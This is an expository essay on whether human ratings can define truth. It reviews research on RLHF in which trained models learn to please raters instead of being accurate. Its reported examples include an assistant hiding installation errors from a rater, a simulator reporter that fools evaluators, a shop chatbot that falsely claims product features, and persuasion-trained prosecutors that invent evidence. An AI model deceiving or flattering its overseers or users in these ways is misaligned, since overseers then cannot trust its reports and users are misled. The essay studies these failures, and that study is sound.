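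## What ratings alone can reveal about truth

If two panels disagree about whether an argument is valid, at least one is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which. A developer who treats ratings as evidence might hope to find out by hiring more raters. Whether that would work depends on what kinds of mistakes raters make.

### Adding raters

Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, it concerns a group that decides by majority vote between two possible answers, such as guilty or innocent. The theorem assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong (competence), and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is (independence). Under these assumptions, larger groups are more likely to be right, and their chance of being right approaches certainty as they grow.

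If three raters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right about 65% of the time. Increasing the panel from eleven raters to 101 raises the majority's chance of being right from about 75% to 98%. If each rater is right only 30% of the time, as on the first wet-street panel, the same increase lowers that chance from about 8% to almost zero.

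A developer who knew that a panel was this unreliable could still use it by taking the opposite of the majority's choice, but she could not learn from the ratings alone that it was unreliable. Suppose three raters independently judge a long list of arguments. All three have the same accuracy p, on valid and invalid arguments alike, and each pair agrees on 58% of the list. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so p² + (1 − p)² = 0.58. This equation has two solutions, 0.7 and 0.3, so the raters could be usually right or usually wrong. A longer list would give a more precise estimate of the agreement rate, but it would not show which solution is correct.

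The same choice arises in methods that estimate reliability from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's. These methods usually start from the majority's labels, which amounts to assuming, often reasonably, that most raters do better than chance. The developer could also check a few of the arguments herself, but then she would no longer be relying on ratings alone.

### Errors that raters share

The assumption that raters judge independently causes more trouble in practice. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call it "notoriously violated". Raters may have read the same misleading website, or the question may lead them all toward the same answer.

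Suppose three quarters of the questions are plain ones, which each rater gets right 70% of the time, and the rest are traps like the wet street, which each rater gets right 30% of the time. On average, a rater is still right 60% of the time, but a majority of eleven is right about 71% of the time instead of 75%. No panel, however large, does better than 75%, because a very large panel gets nearly every plain question right and nearly every trap wrong. The size of the majority doesn't help identify the traps, since both kinds of question tend to split a panel seventy to thirty.

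This fits Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups", which they prove in place of Condorcet's. Their handbook chapter, *Jury Theorems*, also describes a tension between the assumptions of independence and competence, which the example illustrates. On any one question, the raters' votes are independent, but if the question is a trap, the raters aren't competent. Averaged over all the questions, they are competent, but their votes aren't independent, because a trap misleads most of them at once.

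### Reporting the facts or predicting the rater

A model trained on ratings could learn to answer correctly or to give the answer that raters will believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows why ratings may not distinguish the two.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes a vault where an AI system guards a diamond. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. To do this well, it has to work out what will happen in the room, including whether anyone will tamper with the camera. The developers add a second part, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases that people have labelled after watching the video.

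The reporter could learn to translate what the system has inferred about the room into an answer, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator. Or it could learn to predict what a person watching the video would believe and give that as its answer, which they call the human simulator.

| What happens | What the rater believes | Translator: "Is it there?" | Simulator: "Is it there?" | Whose answer earns reward |
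|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief fails to get in | It is there | Yes | Yes | Both |
| A thief carries the diamond past the camera | It is gone | No | No | Both |
| A thief takes it and clumsily tapes a photo of it over the lens | It is gone | No | No | Both |
| A thief takes it and sends the camera a perfect fake image | It is there | No | Yes | The simulator's |

In the first three cases the rater is right, so the two reporters give the same answers and fit the data equally well. More cases like these would not distinguish them. The last case does, but its rating favors the wrong reporter. If the developers leave that case out because they suspect the rater would be fooled, the remaining data again don't favor the translator, though training may still happen to produce it.

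The same thing can happen with logic. One model might learn to check whether an argument is valid, and another might learn to predict the first wet-street panel. If the panel gets easy arguments right, both models will too. They differ on the wet-street argument, where the model that predicts the panel gets higher ratings.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about this problem. In one example, a model answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The reports don't include sunshine, although the model may be able to infer it. The developers see only the reports, so they cannot make a reward depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

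Friedl and colleagues prove that no feedback-based training method that uses only a model's behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct. A model that gives whatever answers would pass the evaluation also earns the highest possible reward, including when conditions change, so selecting for reward cannot rule it out.

The theorem doesn't show how often training would produce such a model, and it doesn't cover methods that examine a model's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues call a model honest if it reports what it believes, so an honest model with false beliefs would still give false answers.

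Developers can sometimes turn a hidden fact into one they can check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. His observation corrected that position, whereas a vote among astronomers who trusted the calculation would not have.

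*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) takes another approach, in which developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is in each case, then ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. This might work, since some evidence suggests that models internally represent facts they don't reliably state. But a model that had learned to predict the ratings of increasingly careful raters would fit the same data, and it might treat the ideal evaluator as a very careful rater who can still be fooled.

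### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters who judge an AI system's work often see only a summary or a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what models learn from such raters under RLHF. They kept the Bradley-Terry formula but assumed that a rater compares how good she *expects* each outcome to be, given what she saw. With enough comparisons, the reward model learns to predict how good an outcome will look to her, and the language model learns to produce outcomes that look good to her.

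In one example, an AI assistant has to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use a graphics card for calculation. It can install the package normally, and the log will show any errors. It can also add a command that hides error messages, or skip the installation. A successful installation looks the same in the log with or without the command. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure.

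Suppose the installation works half the time. The rater values a success at 6, skipping at 0, a failure with visible errors at −4 and a hidden failure at −8. The true values of the two ways of installing are then:

Normal installation: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1

Hiding errors: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−8) = −1

If the rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log conceals a failure, she values a silent log at 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8. Hiding errors then seems worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = 2.6, so RLHF trains the assistant to hide them. With these numbers, normal installation looks better only if she puts the chance of a concealed failure above 50%. When Lang and colleagues simulated the example with their own numbers, the assistant's behaviour changed exactly where they had calculated it would.

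Too much suspicion also causes problems. In a second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a package for numerical work, and the log normally contains only errors, so an empty log can mean success. If the rater suspects that the assistant skipped the job, the assistant learns to print a long, detailed log that she would rather not read.

Lang and colleagues call the first fault deceptive inflation and the second overjustification. They prove that if the behaviour that looks best to the rater isn't actually the best, it involves at least one of these faults. The proof sets ties aside and assumes that the same events always produce the same log. By their definition, an assistant commits deceptive inflation if it makes the rater overestimate its work by more than the best behaviour would and scores higher for it, whether or not it intends to deceive.

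A developer who knew the rater's beliefs could try to correct for them. This works in the NumPy example, because her choices and beliefs together determine how much she values each outcome. It fails in the CUDA example because a success looks the same to her whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so her choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. A reward that vastly overvalues success with hidden errors would fit every choice she makes.

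Lang and colleagues also tested the correction in four simulated cases. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best behaviour in any of them. RLHF that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

### What a developer must know about raters' beliefs

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, asked what a developer would need to know to make this correction. They describe an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters watching on video approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because from their angle the hand seemed to be holding it. A developer who knew that these raters believed the ball was being held could conclude that they wanted the hand to grasp it, and reward grasping instead.

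In their theory, people judge an outcome by adding up the features they care about. The developer has to know what those features are, how much of each is actually present in each outcome, and how much of each the rater *believes* is present in the examples she judges. Those beliefs must also vary enough to separate the features. If a rater thinks every short program is also safe, the developer can't tell from her scores whether she values shortness or safety.

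One of their examples concerns computer programs with security flaws. Suppose a rater gives a program a score of 5 without noticing its security flaw. If she never notices a flaw in any program, her scores are compatible with any attitude to flaws, and the developer might even infer a reward that favours flaws. Now suppose she gives −3 to a program that seems identical to her except for a flaw she notices. The developer can infer that, by the rater's own standard, a flaw lowers a program's score by 8 points and the first program also deserves −3.

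The developer was able to correct a mistaken rating without asking the rater again only because she knew that the first program had a flaw. The theory assumes that she has this knowledge. Lang and Forré mention that a rater may be unable to judge whether an attempted proof is correct. Her ratings could show that she wants correct proofs, but the developer would have to find out in some other way which proofs are correct.

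Lang and Forré accept that nobody has an exact account of what raters believe. They prove that the developer can use a substitute if it is flexible enough to represent everything the true account could, and if ratings interpreted through it leave no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. For questions of truth, this raises the vault problem again, because the developer would need to find where the model represents whether a proof is correct rather than whether a person would think it is.

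### When raters favour agreement

Sycophancy can result from a shared error of this kind, if raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such ratings makes a model more likely to endorse a user's false belief. With light training, this depends on whether agreeing answers have a higher average score than corrections. Either type of answer can win most comparisons and still have the lower average, because a few large losses may outweigh many narrow wins.

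Suppose a user says that 91 is prime. The model has ten equally likely ways of agreeing and one way of correcting the user. Raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but the tenth is so badly written that they prefer it only 1% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the first nine each score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the correction, and the tenth scores about 4.6 below it. On average, the agreeing answers score about 0.09 below the correction, so very light training makes the model slightly less likely to agree.

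Heavier training has the opposite effect because it concentrates on the highest-scoring answers, which here all agree with the user. With τ at 0.1, as in the earlier wet-street calculation, the odds of agreeing rise about fiftyfold.

Shapira and colleagues' result also implies that approval makes a model more accurate if raters favour corrections strongly enough. To see how common each case is, they took factual questions, added a false suggestion from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Publicly available reward models gave higher average scores to the correcting answers for most prompts, but to the agreeing answers for roughly 30% to 40%. These figures come from test questions and answers generated for the study, so the proportion in ordinary use may differ.

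Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own questions, because they may believe the misconceptions those questions contain.

In *Epistemic Traps* (2026), Xu, Qu and colleagues consider a learner that cannot tell approval from accuracy. It interprets feedback using whichever of its mistaken theories fits best, and its behaviour then determines what feedback it gets next. They prove that, depending on the rewards, such a learner can settle into sycophancy or keep switching in and out of it. More feedback of the same kind may not help, because the learner still interprets it with the same theories.

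### Whether the facts can correct an answer

In the philosophical paper *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) says an answer is answerable to the facts to the extent that a mismatch between them can affect whether a system gives the answer, or whether people accept or withdraw it. Suppose a report states that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead. If the figure comes from a calibrated instrument, a different amount of lead would have produced a different figure, and later checks could expose a fault. If a language model wrote the figure because it is typical of lab reports, the amount of lead in the sample had no influence on it. The sentence means the same in both cases, and it may be true in both.

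Corrective control is a stronger condition. The system, including any people and tools that check its answers, must be able to detect and repair a new error. Reynolds lists five requirements:

- Information about the relevant fact has to reach the system.
- The system has to be able to register a mismatch.
- The check must not simply repeat the original error.
- The mismatch has to be specific enough to guide a correction.
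- The system has to be able to make the correction in time.

A thermometer whose separate monitor correctly warns of drift meets the first four requirements, but it fails the fifth if everyone ignores the warnings.

A panel of raters who share a misconception fails the third requirement, because they repeat the error they are supposed to catch. But a rater who looks for a dry day with a burst pipe gives the developer a check on the wet-street answer. Reynolds accepts that proofs and formal checks can correct errors in logic and mathematics without any observation of the world.

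Reynolds points out that raters' preferences are facts too, and that RLHF can make a model respond to them very accurately. He therefore describes sycophancy as accurately tracking the wrong target. He predicts that preference feedback will make a model's answers fit a conversation better before it makes them more responsive to the facts. Any gains in accuracy should come mostly on questions where raters had relevant evidence, such as records or test results. If accuracy improved just as much on questions raters couldn't check, that would count against his account. He proposes tests but reports no results from real systems, so testing the prediction requires training experiments that measure accuracy separately from approval.

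He expects more from verifiable rewards, because a proof checker or test suite compares answers with something other than a rater's approval. But this comparison stops when training ends. A model that learned arithmetic with a checker may still get a sum wrong later, and nothing will correct the error unless somebody connects the model to a checker again.

### Truth as an assumption

The mathematics depends on Frege's distinction between being true and being taken to be true. Condorcet assumes that a vote can be right or wrong, and Lang and colleagues assume that a hidden failure is bad even if the rater approves the log. To measure sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues must know which user beliefs are false. The results therefore show what follows if the evidential reading is right, but they don't prove that it is.

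Someone who accepts the definitional reading can reject the assumption without contradicting any of the mathematics. If the majority's approval makes an answer correct, a panel of any size is right 100% of the time, and Condorcet's theorem adds nothing. In the vault example, the human simulator becomes the accurate reporter, because the diamond is there whenever the rater approves the answer "yes". That is very hard to believe, but our reason for doubting it comes from what we already think about diamonds rather than from a theorem.

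A more cautious defender can keep the theorems but reinterpret them, saying that the hidden failure is bad because a rater who saw everything would disapprove of it. Lang and colleagues' equations stay the same if the "true" value of an outcome is the value such a rater would give it. The equations require a standard that can differ from the ratings used in training, but that standard can be either a fact independent of anyone's judgment or the approval of a better-informed judge.

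A relativist can do something similar. Members of the first wet-street panel are right 30% of the time by the logicians' standard, and the logicians are right only 10% of the time by that panel's majority standard. Condorcet's formula applies to either figure and gives no reason to prefer one standard to the other. The reason to prefer the logicians' standard is still that a burst pipe could also have made the street wet.

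## Experiments that train for approval and measure accuracy separately

Step (3) is the claim that a factual answer is true if and only if raters approve it. Experimenters can test this by rewarding a model for approval and checking its claims against a standard the raters did not supply.

### A chatbot that sells televisions

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in an imaginary online shop. A customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and sees three products and their prices. The chatbot also has a table of each product's features. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios. The cheapest product had the feature in the first version and lacked it in the second. In the third, the table didn't show whether the product had it.

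They compared chatbots before and after RLHF. The name is a little loose here, because a larger language model played the customer and chose between pairs of conversations. The table was the independent standard, and another language model sorted the replies by whether they claimed that the cheapest product had the feature. These are the shares that did, for a chatbot built on Meta's Llama-3-8B:

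| The cheapest product | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| May or may not have it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, more than 80% of the chatbot's replies received the top satisfaction rating, a much higher share than before. A chatbot built on an older model changed similarly.

The title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for speech produced without regard to whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth. To find out whether the chatbot could no longer identify the facts or had just stopped reporting them, Liang and colleagues also asked it multiple-choice questions about the products and treated the probabilities it gave as its beliefs. Their index of indifference is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the chatbot's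 beliefs and its claims. The index is 1 when the two are uncorrelated and close to 0 when the chatbot always says what it believes or always says the opposite.

The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF. Liang and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had mainly become uncommitted to describing the products correctly, rather than confused about them. It had become more like the human simulator in the vault example, which reports what will satisfy the rater.

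Some of the damage did not involve false statements. One customer asked for an OLED screen, and the table didn't specify the panel type of two of the televisions. Before training, the chatbot told the customer that the panel type wasn't specified. Afterwards it said that the two sets could potentially offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours. Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, which is misleading someone with true statements, and found much more of it after training. That finding is less secure than the one about features, because people who labelled replies for paltering and similar faults agreed barely better than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18). Anyone can check a feature such as a television's resolution in the table.

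### What buyers thought afterwards

The shop and the trained chatbots came from an earlier project, which Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLHS*. They argue that the problem arises because a customer who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that prediction. They therefore trained a second chatbot on ratings made after a language model had simulated the purchase and its outcome. The judge saw whether the product met the customer's requirement before choosing between conversations.

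They then tried both chatbots on 200 people. Each participant had a requirement, questioned a chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
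| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The last row shows a score that doesn't use anyone's rating. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who pays $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product is $500 scores 0.5.

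The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who had only those ratings could not have told which chatbot was misleading people. But the study used only ten shopping scenarios, and the purchases were not real.

### Persuasion as the reward

Rewarding a model for persuading people is closely related to rewarding it for approval. Persuasion is closer to what Frege called taking something to be true, because it depends on what the listener comes to believe, whereas a rater may reward an answer for its tone or length.

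In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to act as prosecutors in real trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor had three turns to persuade a juror, played by another language model, and earned a reward for raising the juror's stated probability of convicting.

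With a stubborn juror, who began at 10%, training increased the average rise in that probability from 0.49 to 0.86 for one prosecutor model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for a larger one. Claims with no basis in the evidence rose from about one per trial to more than six. In one case, Francis Smith was on trial for killing Thomas Millwood in 1804, after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. A prosecutor told the juror, without support from the evidence, that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing. The claim could still be true, so faithfulness to the record, which this experiment measures, is a little different from truth.

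Unlike the shop chatbot, these prosecutors became worse at recognising their own inventions. Teaching them to recognise invented evidence made them almost perfect at it but barely reduced their use of misleading and coercive tactics. Penalising each such tactic in the reward cut the number of these tactics by more than half, but the prosecutors then gained much less in persuasiveness.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how far a reply would shift a person's opinion. In new conversations, a language model drafted at least 12 replies for each turn, and the person received the one with the highest predicted shift. To check accuracy,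 a model with web search rated the factual claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

With open models, choosing replies this way increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Both effects are modest. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and hardly changed persuasion. The largest gap was between two versions of GPT-4o. The later one was 3.5 points more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI had not published how it trained them, so nobody outside the company can say whether persuasion had anything to do with the difference.

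Models persuaded people by packing conversations with factual claims, and the methods that produced more claims tended to produce more inaccurate ones. The inaccuracies themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Listeners did little to discourage inaccurate claims, however. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally linked to persuasion. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up.

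If listeners reward accurate and inaccurate claims alike, accuracy depends on what else shapes the model. In the 2026 study, researchers prompted models to persuade but did not train them to do so. The models' accuracy varied widely, and some were more accurate than the human persuaders. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 95.7% of a persuasive chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold, although it made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the 2025 experiments. This result covers only one model at one time, but it shows that a persuasive chatbot can be accurate.

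### What earlier experiments had found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a developer optimises hard for a reward model's score. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised for a smaller model's score, the gold score at first rose too and then fell. When they picked the highest-scoring of many answers, the gold score's gain roughly followed

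gain = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is greatest at d = α/2β and has disappeared by d = α/β. If α is 2 and β is 0.5, for example, the gain peaks at 2 when d is 2, and is gone when d is 4.

This result shows a problem with imperfect predictions of approval, because the gold score stood in for approval. A reward model that predicted approval perfectly would remove this problem but not the one in the television shop, where customers liked the conversations that misled them.

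Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view to a correct one. In *RLHS*, training on immediate ratings slightly increased a standard measure of sycophancy, from 0.685 to 0.700, while training on ratings given after the outcome lowered it to 0.667. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), people who discussed personal conflicts with a model rated the quality of flattering replies higher and trusted the flattering model more. Users had similarly liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew.

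In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per item to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages and its solutions to programming problems. The researchers measured accuracy with an answer key for the passage questions and tests for the programs. After RLHF, the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points for the passage questions and 18 for the programs.

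### Rewarding accuracy instead

The results above don't mean that training has to make models less accurate. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model has a probability p of guessing right. The expected reward for guessing is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If "I don't know" earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, guessing is never worse than abstaining. If it earns 0, guessing has the higher expected reward only when p is above one half. When p is 0.3, for example, the expected reward for guessing is −0.4, so abstaining is better.

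They tested this on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model documents to consult. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| +1 for correct, −1 for anything else | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| +1 for correct, 0 for abstaining, −1 for wrong | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

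The scheme that produced the most correct answers also produced twice as many wrong answers as the scheme that allowed for not knowing the answer. A developer therefore has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, even when an answer key determines which answers are wrong.

Averaged over four sets of questions, RLHF raised the model's share of correct answers from 37.7% to 42.9% when the model had documents, but lowered it from 32.1% to 20.7% when it had none. A second model showed the same pattern with smaller changes. These results loosely fit Reynolds' prediction that preference feedback improves accuracy mainly where evidence is available, although he meant evidence available to raters.

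It also counts against *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025), which argues that RLHF makes models indifferent to truth by design, because it rewards seeming sincere and gives accuracy no weight. Raters often favour the accurate answer when they can recognise it, and training on their choices can then make a model more accurate.

A model may even become more accurate than the labels it is trained on. Suppose people label thousands of simple arguments and get a random 30% wrong. Arguments of a valid form will still usually have the label "valid", so a model that learns this pattern and applies it everywhere corrects the 30%. It could not do this for the wet-street argument, where 70% of the first panel made the same mistake, because it would learn that mistake as the pattern.

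In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, used in place of fallible people. The large models usually became more accurate than the small ones, though the method worked less well for predicting which answers people prefer. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) used no outside labels. Their method searches for a set of answers that fit together and that the model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On several tasks, this worked better than training on labels from crowdworkers and about as well as training on the answer key.

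If those crowdworkers' labels had defined the correct answers, no model could have done better than the labels.

### Is the standard another group's approval?

A relativist can say that these experiments compared one group's approval with another's. On her account, customers in the television shop approved of the chatbot but the people who wrote the table did not. In the courtroom, the juror was convinced but whoever checked the evidence was not.

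Measures of accuracy sometimes do compare a model's answers with another group's verdict. For one measure, Cheng and colleagues took Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and other users had judged them to be in the wrong, then counted how often models took the writer's side. A relativist may fairly ask why the Reddit users should be right. The labels for paltering also depend heavily on who is labelling.

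In other experiments, the same evaluator made both assessments. Wei, Desai and colleagues used one language model as both the juror and the auditor that looked for invented evidence. Its probability of convicting rose with the number of claims it flagged as unsupported, so the difference between its assessments came from its task and what it compared the speech with. In the *RLHS* study, the same customers, with the same requirements, gave a rating of 3.74 and then 2.65 after learning something about a television.

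How far a standard depends on people's verdicts also varies a good deal:

| Standard | What people decide | What they leave to something else |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Which answer to write down | Whether that answer is right |
| Executed code | What the program is for and which inputs to try | What the program outputs |
| Checked proof | The axioms, the rules and the statement to prove | Whether each step follows the rules |
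| Later event | What to look for and how to describe it | Whether it happens |

An answer key depends on people the most, because each entry records somebody's conclusion, and errors like those in FrontierMath can remain until somebody checks again. But the people who write the key usually reach their conclusions by calculating or looking things up, and they do so before the model answers. The televisions in the shop's table are imaginary, so a set has 4K resolution only because somebody listed it that way. Even that decision is about the television, not the chatbot's reply.

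A program's output doesn't depend on whether people approve of it. Suppose a hundred raters approve a program that is supposed to sort numbers, but when somebody runs it on 3, 1, 2, it prints 3, 1, 2. Another vote would not change that output. People still decided that "sort" means smallest first, and they could have chosen a bad test input, such as 1, 2, 3, which a program that prints its input unchanged would pass.

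A proof checker applies fixed rules to each line of a proof. People who reject one of the rules, as some mathematicians reject the rule that every statement is either true or false, may refuse to call the theorem true but can still accept that it follows from those rules. A relativist has a point about which logic to use, but whether the theorem follows in a given system doesn't vary from person to person. A bug could make the checker give a wrong result, though people usually find bugs not by voting but by running the checker or reading its code.

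Later events depend least on people's verdicts. If a chatbot says that the last train leaves at 23:40 but it leaves at 23:20, everyone who trusts the answer will miss the train, even if they all approved it and no fact-checker grades it.

A relativist can rightly say that reading the program's output, the checker's message or the station clock involves judgment. So does reading the record of what the raters approved. A relativist who avoids Husserl's regress by treating the raters' votes as plain facts has no obvious reason not to treat the program's output the same way.

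### Whether approval could define these results as errors

The experiments show approval and accuracy diverging under particular conditions, such as when the judge can't see a product's features or when the reward is for changing someone's mind. They don't settle what truth is. Peirce, who defined truth as the opinion inquiry would finally reach, could accept all the results, and so could Frege, who held that truth doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

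The definitional reading has more difficulty, at least if it defines a correct answer as one the training judge approves. On that definition, the shop chatbot improved. When it won approval by claiming a feature that was missing, its claim was correct, so the researchers had no error to report. The definition also rules out the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after RLHF, because any answer they accept is correct.

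A relativist can describe this result by saying that the answers were wrong by the answer key and right by the evaluators' approval, and that a developer who cares about the key should change the training. But she can't say that the evaluators were mistaken if their own approval sets the standard for them. Yet the evaluators were trying to answer the same questions the key covers, and a person who had accepted a program would presumably want to know that it failed.

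Defenders of the definitional reading can instead count the buyers' second, better-informed rating, which lets them call the chatbot's claims errors. But the buyers were better informed only in that they had learned whether the television had the feature, so the definition relies on the fact it was supposed to replace. A defender might avoid mentioning the feature by letting buyers rate the answer after a month of use. But many people can't tell 8K from 4K across a living room, so a buyer might still be happy after a month with a 4K set that the chatbot had wrongly told her was 8K.
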